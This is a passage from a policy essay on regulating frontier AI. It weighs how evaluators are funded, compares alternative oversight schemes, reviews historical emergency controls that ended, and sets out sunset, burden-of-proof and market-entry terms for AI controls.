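Replacing METR with a commercial auditor would not remove the conflict. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce has so far done no paid evaluations, but according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. The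 suspicion that evaluators would prop up an unnecessary regime applies more to firms that depend on audit fees than to a nonprofit that depends on donations, because donors can keep funding METR after a law expires, while a commercial auditor loses its customers when audits are no longer compulsory.

### Other ways to organise the job

Approval regulation, the approach in *Certified Safe*, would judge each model instead of each company, so an incumbent's past approvals would protect it less than a standing licence would. But the agency would decide largely on evidence the applicant supplied, and it could also charge the applicant fees. American drug companies have paid fees toward the review of their own medicines since 1992, which speeds up decisions but leaves the agency partly dependent on the industry.

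*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a market of private regulators for AI. A government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check the firms' results and could withdraw their licences. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

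Competition could also make the regulators lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to securities that later failed. The problem would be worse in frontier AI because the regulators would have so few potential clients. With six developers and three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average and would lose half its income if one left. The government's audits are meant to prevent this, but they require expertise that the government lacks, which was the reason for using private regulators. Existing private regulators might also oppose licences for new ones, and the argument about entry would then recur among the regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not suit every case. It seems better suited to markets with thousands of potential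 clients, such as companies that use AI in hiring, than to frontier AI.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. Ball doubts that one central regulator would work, partly for reasons of political economy. Instead, a developer could choose oversight by one of several private bodies authorised by the government. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users did with its models. A developer that found every body too demanding could stay out and face the ordinary law, so no private body could shut it out of the market.

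The legal protection would be a privilege that favors large developers. Suppose certification cost $20 million a year and shielded developers from certain lawsuits. A large developer that expected to pay $50 million a year in those lawsuits would save $30 million by joining. A small one that expected to pay $5 million would lose $15 million by joining, so it would stay out and remain exposed to them. The large developers would then defend the scheme, while most of the people who could no longer sue them would not know it until they were harmed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom between private bodies, but those address leniency and would not stop beneficiaries from defending the protection.

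The least demanding alternative is a register. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers of the most advanced models tell the government how they trained them, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. Developers would not have to pass any test or meet any standard, and the government would keep the information confidential. A new firm could comply cheaply, and officials could learn about the industry without needing its permission.

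However, commercial customers could buy only registered models, so the government could halt a dangerous one by suspending its registration. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and hopes the register could grow into an agency if the evidence later justified one. A power to suspend registration is close to a power to license, and can easily become one. Minnesota introduced a certificate of registration for watchmakers in 1943. The state later turned it into a licence, with an apprenticeship, an examination and a yearly renewal, and repealed it only when fewer than 100 watchmakers were left.

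## Emergency controls that ended, and what ended them

Watchmaking in Minnesota was a dying trade, but governments have also lifted controls on thriving activities, sometimes within months. Three twentieth-century cases and two AI cases are evidence that emergency controls don't always outlast the emergency.

### Price and production controls after the Second World War

During the Second World War, the Office of Price Administration capped the prices of most goods and rationed petrol, meat, sugar and shoes. At the peak it froze almost 90 percent of retail food prices, according to Nuremberg Media's *US Congress Reinstates Office of Price Administration* (2021). General price control ended within 15 months of Japan's surrender, even though the war is one of Higgs's main examples of the ratchet.

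Producers and retailers lobbied to end price control, while most consumers seem to have wanted to keep it. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, March 1, 1946* (1946) records the postmaster general, Robert Hannegan, telling colleagues that businessmen were very vocal against price control but that "the rank and file" wanted it continued. In June Congress passed an extension so weak that Truman vetoed it, as he told the public in his *Radio Address to the Nation on Price Controls* (1946). A Texas senator blocked a temporary extension, and the controls lapsed at midnight on 30 June. Time magazine reported that telegrams to the White House ran 50 to 1 in Truman's favour.

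Food prices rose by 14 percent and the cost of living by 6 percent in less than a month. Voters complained, and Congress revived the Office of Price Administration under a law that also planned for the agency's end (U.S. Congress, 1946). Congress aimed to make general controls unnecessary by the middle of 1947. If the president thought some goods would still need control after that, he had to recommend an agency "other than the Office of Price Administration" to run it. Price officials who argued for keeping a control would therefore not have been saving their own agency.

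The revived controls soon failed. Sellers held goods back in the hope of higher prices, and meat ran short. Truman told reporters that freeing meat prices would make the shortage worse, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project, but he freed them in October. On 9 November, four days after Republicans won both houses of Congress, he ended all wage controls and all price controls except those on sugar, rice and rents. In his statement (Truman Library, 1946), he accused some sellers of withholding goods "deliberately to force decontrol". He also said that many shortages had disappeared and that price control under the weakened law had lost the public support it needed.

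The economist Gary Anderson's *The 1946 Voter Revolt Against Government Regulation* (1991) credits voters with ending US price control. At the time, the New Zealand newspaper The Press was less sure. Its article *Decontrol in U.S.A* (1946) said Truman might have lifted the controls even if the Democrats had won, because price control had been decaying since the end of the war or earlier. Time reported that the price-control agency had already suspended ceilings on $3 billion worth of industrial equipment and on hundreds of minor items such as fly swatters and flowerpots.

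Rent control lasted longer. Truman kept it because housing was still desperately short, but tenants also knew exactly what they would lose from repeal and could organise against it. New York State later took over the federal programme there, and rules descended from it still cover some apartments.

Controls on production ended sooner. The War Production Board, which had told factories what they could make, closed in November 1945. Early in 1946, though, Truman still promised to use the remaining powers over materials "vigorously" to hold prices down. After the Korean War began, Congress restored powers over both prices and production in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The price controls ended again in 1953, but the rest of the Act survived, and in 2023 President Biden applied it to AI.

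### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1979

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species into the cells of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that work should resume, but only with safeguards.

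The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research in the United States, turned those safeguards into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of containment. Laboratories at the lowest level resembled ordinary hospital laboratories, while scientists at the highest level worked through gloves fixed in the wall of an airtight cabinet. Universities that took NIH money had to comply, but private companies did not.

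Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The revision did not take effect until 2 January 1979. He blames the NIH for part of the delay, because it had written no procedure for changing the rules. Opponents of the research also demanded more hearings and environmental reviews, and Friends of the Earth sued to stop all of the research. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot counts 16 bills that members of Congress introduced on the subject in 1977 alone. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and none reached the floor of either house.

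New evidence made it easier to relax the rules. Most experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. The 1979 guidelines lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. They also set out how anyone could propose a change. Talbot reports that the NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months, mostly to loosen them.

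The 1979 guidelines allowed for their own elimination once nobody needed them. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), that had not happened by 1990, when parts of the Asilomar agreement were still in force. The moratorium ended completely, but the guidelines shrank to a lighter, lasting form of oversight that had not existed before 1974. Higgs could fairly call this remaining oversight a small ratchet.

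No company profited from the containment rules. They restricted the same scientists who had proposed them, so those scientists had a strong interest in finding the work safe. Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* accordingly covers the Falmouth meeting under "the politics of risk assessment". Fredrickson and Talbot, both NIH officials, also had reasons to describe the relaxation as a response to science. Still, by 1983 thousands of laboratories had used the technique without any demonstrated harm, so the finding that the work was safe has held up well.

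Such a finding would be harder for AI developers to produce. K-12 stayed much the same from one year to the next, so evidence about it remained useful. A study showing that this year's AI systems can safely automate research would be much weaker evidence about next year's.

### Encryption exports, 1996 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each bit added to the key doubles the time needed to try every possible key. For years the State Department generally refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits, with exceptions for uses such as banking. In January 1997 somebody broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At the same speed a 56-bit key would have taken 26 years to break, but by 1999 campaigners with far more computing power had broken one in under a day.

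Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. But most software companies did not want to make two versions of each product, so the export limit also weakened the encryption Americans could buy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, supporters of the controls included the Justice Department, the FBI and the National Security Agency, which wanted to keep reading the messages of criminals and terrorists. They would accept strong encryption if a third party held a spare key for the authorities. In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, went further and asked Congress to require such access in products sold inside the United States.

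The controls hurt the largest companies in the industry. Microsoft and America Online joined more than 100 companies and organisations, including the National Rifle Association, in a coalition to end them. An industry-friendly study estimated that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. Privacy groups also wanted the controls ended, but for different reasons, so this was a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition against a control.

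The government eased the controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list of munitions to the Commerce Department, and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add spare keys within two years. In September 1998 it dropped that condition. In September 1999 it announced an end to almost all limits on retail products, and it issued the new rules in January 2000. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) quotes a New York Times report that the White House had acted despite pressure from the Justice Department, the FBI and intelligence agencies.

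Bill Clinton was president throughout, so a change of government cannot explain the retreat. By 1999 a majority of the House had sponsored the SAFE bill (unrelated to the AI bill of the same name), which would have lifted most of the controls. It never passed, but CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, said it "really provided the impetus" for the new policy. Judges in one of several court cases had also held that publishing encryption code was protected speech. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* adds two possible causes, the spread of knowledge about cryptography and industry's fear of losing foreign sales, and notes that scholars have done little to establish how much each one mattered.

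The evidence showed that the controls no longer worked, but not that the danger had passed. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A Swiss company had rebuilt a restricted American program from source code printed in a book, which anyone could legally export. A veto on releasing AI models could lose its purpose in the same way if foreign developers published equally capable open-weight models.

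In return, the National Security Agency could still examine products before export, companies had to report where their products went, and the administration backed a new FBI centre for dealing with encrypted evidence. The journalist Rachel Chalmers wrote that the administration had "paid off the opponents of encryption export". An agency may give up a control more readily if it keeps some of the information the control provided.

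Encryption is an imperfect example because the limits began as a routine Cold War restriction, not a response to a sudden crisis. After 1996, however, the Commerce Department's rules rested on the export-control emergency declared in 1994. Officials lifted most of the encryption limits while presidents kept renewing that emergency, so a count of renewals would not show this change. The weak keys that companies added in the 1990s to satisfy the export rules remained a security risk long afterward. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using them.

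### Two AI controls that ended in 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs, security measures and safety tests to the government. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed implementing this requirement through regular reports. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

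Industry groups had accepted the reporting duty but had not fought for it. CCIA (2024) supported the effort but asked for reports once or twice a year rather than quarterly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked for yearly reports in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024). No large developer seems to have campaigned to save the duty after the election. That fits the economics of sunk costs, since a report costs little to file, keeps nobody out of the market and leaves a firm with no investment to protect. The idea survived in California, which later used the same computing threshold in its own law.

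The AI diffusion rule was shorter-lived. The outgoing Biden administration issued it on 15 January 2025, and companies were to comply from 15 May. It divided the world into close allies, adversaries and a large middle group of countries whose purchases of advanced chips it would limit. It would also have put the first export controls on the trained parameters of AI models, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

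Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had told the government that the company "strongly supports" the rule and wanted it preserved and strengthened. Buyers in the middle group could buy the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) asked the government to lower that limit because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below it.

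Anthropic stood to gain from the rule. It estimated that by 2027 training could cost ten times as much in countries with older chips as in countries with current ones, which is a large increase in rivals' costs by Salop and Scheffman's reasoning. It also wanted new AI data centres built in America "and by American firms". But sunk costs cannot explain its support, because the rule had not yet taken effect and Anthropic had spent nothing on complying with it. The company told Fortune that national security "is bigger than the interest of any single company", and it had argued for chip controls before this rule existed.

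Other incumbents opposed the rule. Nvidia, which would have lost sales, called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls*. The Digital Insider's *US slams brakes on AI Diffusion Rule, hardens chip export curbs* also lists Microsoft and Oracle among the objectors. The administration gave similar reasons for rescinding the rule, citing harm to innovation and to relations with other countries. This does not show that the companies persuaded it, since the new president had promised lighter regulation anyway.

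Chip controls continued after the AI Diffusion Rule ended. On the day it announced the rule's end, the Commerce Department published guidance that gave exporters new duties to check their customers (Morrison Foerster, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, 2025). Eighteen months later, the department introduced its rule on overseas data centres.

### What the five cases have in common

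| Control | Did incumbents gain from it? | Did an organised group lose by it? | Did new evidence reduce the fear? | Did the government change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price controls, 1942–46 | No | Yes, producers and retailers | Partly, as shortages eased | Congress did, days before the end |
| Recombinant DNA rules, 1974–79 | No | Yes, scientists | Yes | Yes, but two years earlier |
| Encryption export limits, eased 1996–2000 | No | Yes, technology companies | No, but it showed that the limits were failing | No |
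| AI reporting duty, 2023–25 | Hardly | Barely, as the burden was small | No | Yes |
| AI diffusion rule, 2025 | Some did, others lost | Yes, chipmakers and cloud companies | No | Yes |

These cases are good evidence against the claim that all emergency controls persist. They hardly test the narrower claim that controls persist when incumbents gain, because the leading firms as a group did not profit from the control in any of them. Airline deregulation is a better test, because Congress passed it even though most of the large airlines objected.

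Apart from price control, all of these restrictions rested on guidelines, regulations or orders that officials could change without a vote in Congress, which probably also made them easier to end. If one of the 16 recombinant DNA bills had passed, the NIH could not have loosened the rules every three months.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, expects restraints on AI development to fail because doctors, farmers, software developers and many others benefit from better AI, and no administration could hold out against them indefinitely. The cases give this argument limited support. Consumers were the largest group affected by price control and mostly wanted to keep it, but organised producers defeated them. Stigler would have expected that result, and the people who would gain from AI systems not yet built are at least as hard to organise as consumers were.

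Five cases cannot show which of the four conditions matters most, especially because several usually occurred together. These cases are also known largely because people fought over them in public. An order that officials quietly withdraw after a month produces no court rulings, anniversaries or histories, so short-lived controls are probably more common than the record suggests, and it is hard to say what share of controls end early.

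Ending controls quickly can also do harm. Consumer prices were on average 14 percent higher in 1947 than in 1946, although some of that rise would have come whenever the controls ended. If Truman's account of sellers withholding goods is accurate, an industry forced the government to end controls while inflation was still a danger.

The two AI controls ended without any finding that the risks had fallen. When Anthropic warned in 2025 that smugglers were moving advanced chips into China, Nvidia dismissed the stories as tall tales, Fortune reported. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate that smuggling of computers containing the company's chips appeared to be happening. The diffusion rule might not have prevented this, since smugglers were already evading the older controls. But the government dropped the rule after Nvidia, which had sales at stake,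 had helped play down the danger and before the company acknowledged it.

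## Rules meant to make a control end and keep the market open

A new administration dropped the diffusion rule because it disliked the rule, while patent secrecy orders last for decades because the agencies that asked for them also renew them. A legislature that wants an AI control to last as long as the danger does has to write that into the control. It can require officials to justify the control again at fixed times, and it can reduce what incumbents gain from the control so that they have less reason to defend it.

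### Sunset clauses

Repealing an ordinary American statute takes the House, the Senate and the president, so its defenders can usually save it by keeping the support of any one of the three. Under a sunset clause, the statute expires unless its defenders win all three. That weakens incumbents and agencies, but they remain better organised than the firms the control has kept out, and each renewal gives them a new occasion to lobby.

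The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a well-known test of expiry dates. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. It then kept renewing those two, along with a 2004 power to watch foreign "lone wolf" suspects who had no known link to a terrorist group.

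The deadlines did help produce one large change. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business-records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the powers next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress let them lapse briefly and restored them in a law that ended bulk collection. All three powers expired on 15 March 2020. Congress came close to reviving them that spring, but President Trump threatened a veto and House leaders withdrew the bill. By then the agency had already shut down the smaller phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection, so it had less to defend. Investigators could still use the powers in cases they had opened before the expiry.

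Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a longer record. Since 2008 it has let intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. Congress extended the deadline by 10 days and then by 45 (The Washington Times, 2026). The section's repeal took effect automatically on 12 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

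Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support for renewing the surveillance powers collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. Nobody had found that the surveillance was no longer needed. The privacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms.

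The surveillance also continued, because a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire and the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can go on until 17 March 2027. Six days before the repeal, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley had asked the secretary of state to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap.

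In November members of both parties were trying to restore the law before the new Congress arrived. One plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Congress had done with a short extension in December 2023. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, points out that the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed the programme. More than 25 civil society groups objected that an extension without proper debate and a vote would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". Putting an extension in a must-pass bill lets Congress avoid the separate decision that a sunset clause is supposed to force.

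Supporters of expiry dates value them more for the bargaining they cause than for ending powers. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) called the deadline an opportunity for Congress to take an active part in oversight. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* counted 56 changes to the law in the 2024 renewal. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law cannot explain the whole drop, because it mostly wrote into statute approval procedures that the FBI already had, but the approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to use its powers more carefully.

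The lapse has strengthened the reformers' position because Section 702's supporters now need Congress to act, as the reformers did while it was in force. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants agencies to get a warrant before searching Americans' data, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

In both cases the powers served agencies, not companies, and the agencies kept most of them for many years. For an AI control, the details around the expiry date would matter as much as the date. Licences and orders issued under the control could outlive it unless the expiry clause also ended them, after a fixed wind-down period. The clause would also have to forbid officials from reimposing the same restriction under a different statute. Presidents did this when they used emergency declarations to keep lapsed export controls in force.

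### Approval within weeks and a limit on total length

Elizabeth Goitein proposes that a president's declaration of a national emergency lapse after 30 days unless Congress approves it, under procedures that guarantee a quick vote. Congress would also have to approve each yearly renewal, and no emergency could exceed a fixed total length.

Presidents would lose most from this change. A president can now keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, but under Goitein's rule would need a majority in both houses. The 2019 border emergency would have ended within weeks, since both houses voted against it.

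A limit on total length is useful when a legislature approves renewals out of habit. A ten-year limit would have ended 24 of the 53 national emergencies in force in June 2026. A president could evade the limit by declaring a new emergency over the same facts the next day, so the law would have to forbid that. Lawyers could still argue about whether the facts were the same. For example, a licensing regime for automated research might begin as a response to cyberattacks and continue as a response to biological weapons.

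Pennsylvania's voters adopted a similar rule in May 2021, with a limit of 21 days. The governor had routinely renewed the state's emergency over opioid overdoses since 2018, but under the new rule it ended in August 2021 because legislative leaders declined to extend it. Overdoses were still killing thousands of Pennsylvanians a year.

Goitein's rule might not cover the AI controls a president is most likely to use. Reform bills of this kind have generally exempted sanctions emergencies declared under IEEPA, the 1977 emergency economic powers act, and a control on foreign access to models could use the same statute. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic probably rested on permanent export-control law, which requires no emergency. To cover such orders, Congress would have to define the rule by an order's effect and require congressional approval for any order that keeps a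 model off the market for more than 30 days.

### Outside review, published reasons and the burden of proof

An outside reviewer, unlike the agency that runs a control, would not lose staff or early access if the control ended. A legislature can also instruct the reviewer to report both the harm from needless restriction and the risk of ending the control.

The patent records only partly support outside review, because the defence agencies reassessed their own secrecy orders in 1945 and 1979. The orders they gave up are evidence that forcing an agency to decide helps end controls, but they don't show how much an outside reviewer would add. The reviewer would also need a legal right to see the files of the agency and the licensed firms.

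Governments can evade outside review by controlling the reviewer. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance under Section 702. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. A reviewer with a fixed term and its own funding would be harder to disable, and the law could let a control lapse if the reviewer's post stayed empty.

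A duty to publish reasons helps firms and researchers who want to challenge a renewal, because it gives them something specific to dispute. A loose duty achieves little. For example, the reasons published for November's renewal of the 1979 Iran emergency did not mention the open conflict between the United States and Iran. A stricter duty would require officials to state what harm they expect, what they have learned since the last renewal and what finding would lead them to end the control.

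Officials can still classify the answers. In April, Cotton and Senator Mark Warner, who lead the Senate intelligence committee, asked for the surveillance court's March order to be published within 15 days. It was still secret in December, so the public had to follow the debate over renewing Section 702 without it. A standard for companies in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the full text of its June proposal, would also suit governments. Under it, a reader of a developer's public risk report should be able to reach a conclusion about overall risk similar to that of someone with all the information.

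If the government must show that the danger continues, unclear evidence counts against keeping the control. Otherwise, a firm that wants the control lifted may have to prove that its research is safe, and there may be no known way to do that. Under one option in the Anthropic framework, an agency would have to sue before imposing a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first, but the restriction would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it.

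The standard of proof could matter more than who carries the burden. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example, where wrongly lifting a halt was ten times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the country was better off keeping the halt while the chance of danger was above about 9 percent. A court that applied the usual standard would lift the halt even at 40 percent. The government should therefore have to show that the risk exceeds a stated level, which can be below 50 percent.

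Stating the level requires both a probability and a size of harm. Anthropic has suggested a size. Under a draft bill that Politico obtained in October, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The probability of harm is harder to assess. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that the subjectivity of risk assessment makes a system based on it "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgements about blocking them are unavoidable given the current science. An agency might therefore satisfy a court with one alarming expert report,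 or lose before a sceptical judge even though the danger was real.

### Deadlines and costs for new firms

Rules that help entrants can weaken a control's defenders even if the control stays. New firms most need protection from delays such as World Airways' six-year wait at the Civil Aeronautics Board. Trump's adviser David Sacks has warned that Amodei's plan would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Fortune (2026), which quoted him, replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. Restaurants are a poor comparison and the airline board a closer one, because opening a restaurant does not take $1 billion.

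A deadline stops a regulator from refusing applicants by doing nothing, but the law has to settle what happens when the deadline passes. Automatic approval could allow the release of an untested model, and automatic refusal would let the regulator refuse by doing nothing again. A safer rule would refund the applicant's fee and let the applicant ask a judge to order a decision. Agencies can also restart the review period by calling an application incomplete. To prevent this, the regulator could publish a fixed list of required documents and have a short period to say that one is missing.

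The cost of testing is easier to reduce. In the earlier worked example, the third firm stayed out because complying cost $2.1 billion at the start and would have left it $50 million short after ten years. A grant of slightly more than $50 million, about a fortieth of the entry cost, would bring it in. If the two incumbents had already paid to comply, the third firm's entry would turn them against the control they had defended, because instead of being worth $1.55 billion to each of them, it would cost each of them $200 million.

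The government could instead remove the sunk cost by building the secure facilities itself, paying for the first audits, and charging each firm 210 a year for ten years in place of the 2,100. With the third firm outside the market, each incumbent would take in 400 a year and pay 230, leaving 170. Without the control, it would face a third competitor and earn 225. It would therefore favour repeal in every year, because it would never have paid for its protection in advance. The third firm would still lose 5 a year if it entered, so it would stay out. This arrangement would stop the incumbents from turning against repeal, but it would not open the market while the control lasted.

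Eligibility rules could defeat the purpose of a grant. Money reserved for small firms would help university groups and developers who adapt open-weight models, but it would exclude a start-up that had raised $1 billion, the entrant incumbents have most reason to fear. A grant for any firm's first licence would cover both, if incumbents could not collect it through new subsidiaries.

The Anthropic framework suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund, mainly so that they do not depend on the developers they judge. A fund that paid for every evaluation would also spare newcomers the fee. Whether it helped them overall would depend on how much they had to contribute, which the framework does not specify. None of these arrangements has been tried on frontier AI, so the case for them rests on arithmetic rather than experience.

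### Existing models and competition reviews

Equal fees do little for entrants if existing models are exempt from the tests. An emergency order could give those models a temporary permit, perhaps for six months, after which they would have to meet the standard for new ones. Incumbents would lose the advantage American truckers had when they could add vehicles under an old certificate. Incumbent AI developers would have an incentive to present each new model as an update of a permitted one, so the permit should cover a stated level of capability rather than a product name.

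Under the Anthropic framework, an agency would hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", but the suggested remedies could affect developers unequally. A developer that commits a violation could be barred from deploying further models until it fixes the problem, while limits on models already in use are reserved for "extreme cases". During a dispute, an incumbent could therefore keep selling its current model, while a newcomer waiting to deploy its first would have nothing to sell.

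Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period would favour followers. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later models. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes the November rules as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. On that reading, the leading developers would have to wait, while a firm further behind could use its best model at once. An incumbent that mainly wanted to keep others out would not choose such a rule, though the follower's advantage would disappear as it caught up.

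A competition review at each renewal would show whether the market was still open. The antitrust authorities could publish the number of applications and approvals, how long each decision took and how market shares had changed. Regular reviews would have shown that the airline board was admitting no new major airlines long before a Senate subcommittee found out.

A market could be closed even if no applicant had been refused, because a high enough barrier discourages firms from applying. Reviewers would therefore have to ask investors and engineers about companies they had decided not to start. The authorities would also be badly placed to judge the danger, so they could reasonably have the power to make the licensing body respond publicly to their findings, but not to end the control.

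### Terms for an antitrust waiver

A waiver lets competitors make agreements that the law would otherwise forbid, so its terms have to be tighter than a licence's. It could cover test methods, test results, security threats and incident reports, and exclude prices, customers, release dates and how much research each company does.

The last exclusion is a problem for a slowdown, which is an agreement to do less of some kinds of research. The companies could supply the measurements and the government could set the limit. Officials would then be responsible for the pace, and an excluded rival could challenge their decision in court.

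Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is an existing model for such rules. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition could not achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods.

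An AI waiver would need to expire sooner, because five years is a long time in this industry. It should also let any qualified developer join on equal terms. Otherwise the members could write a testing standard around their own methods without outsiders finding out until later. Private conversations would be the simplest way to evade these limits, so a company should lose its protection for anything it agreed to outside the recorded meetings.

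Amodei has accepted a similar principle for safety law. In his November essay, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he opposes letting compliance with AI legislation shield companies from liability for the harm they cause.

### Exit terms in current proposals

Few of these safeguards appear in the main proposals. The table compares the terms for entering or leaving each regime. The entries for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act come from its sponsors' one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. "None stated" there means that the summary contains none, though the bill's text may contain more. The entries for the November principles come from the passages that Stanton, Lifland and Parekh quote or summarise. The last row covers the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senator Josh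 Hawley introduced in September 2025.

| Proposal | End date | Test for ending | Who decides | How an entrant gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026: pause on advanced AI | None stated | A new federal regulator is running, with clear rules and model reviews | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | None stated | None stated for the duties; a ban on further models ends when the developer corrects its violations | An agency reviews at least yearly which developers are covered; courts could decide on remedies | Exempt below the size thresholds; above them, the same duties as incumbents, with no deadline for decisions |
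| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | None stated | None stated for the rules; the wait for each new model is 60 to 90 days at first | A "qualified agency" may lengthen the wait | Exempt until at or near the frontier; after that, none stated |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Seven years after enactment | None stated | Congress, by renewing the programme or not | Must join the testing programme before deploying; no deadline for decisions |

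The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, so only its pause is meant to end. The pause would end when a regulator is ready, whether or not the danger has fallen, so anyone who wanted to prolong it could hold up the regulator's budget or appointments. MeriTalk instead describes the pause as lasting until Congress establishes safety rules, which could take much longer than having an agency write them. Developers would need to know which test applied, because under the summary a company that resumed too soon would face the "corporate death penalty" and people could face up to 20 years in prison.

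Anthropic presents its framework as standing regulation, so the lack of an end date does not break a promise of temporary rules. But both of its proposals make tightening easier than loosening. Under the June framework, policymakers could start with lighter rules and revisit them as capabilities advance. In November Amodei wanted an agency to have discretion to increase the waiting period "substantially", and the quoted passage does not mention shortening it. Parekh's second article, *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls the combined powers to test and block models "something close to a license to train". A licence of that importance would usually come with a deadline for decisions.

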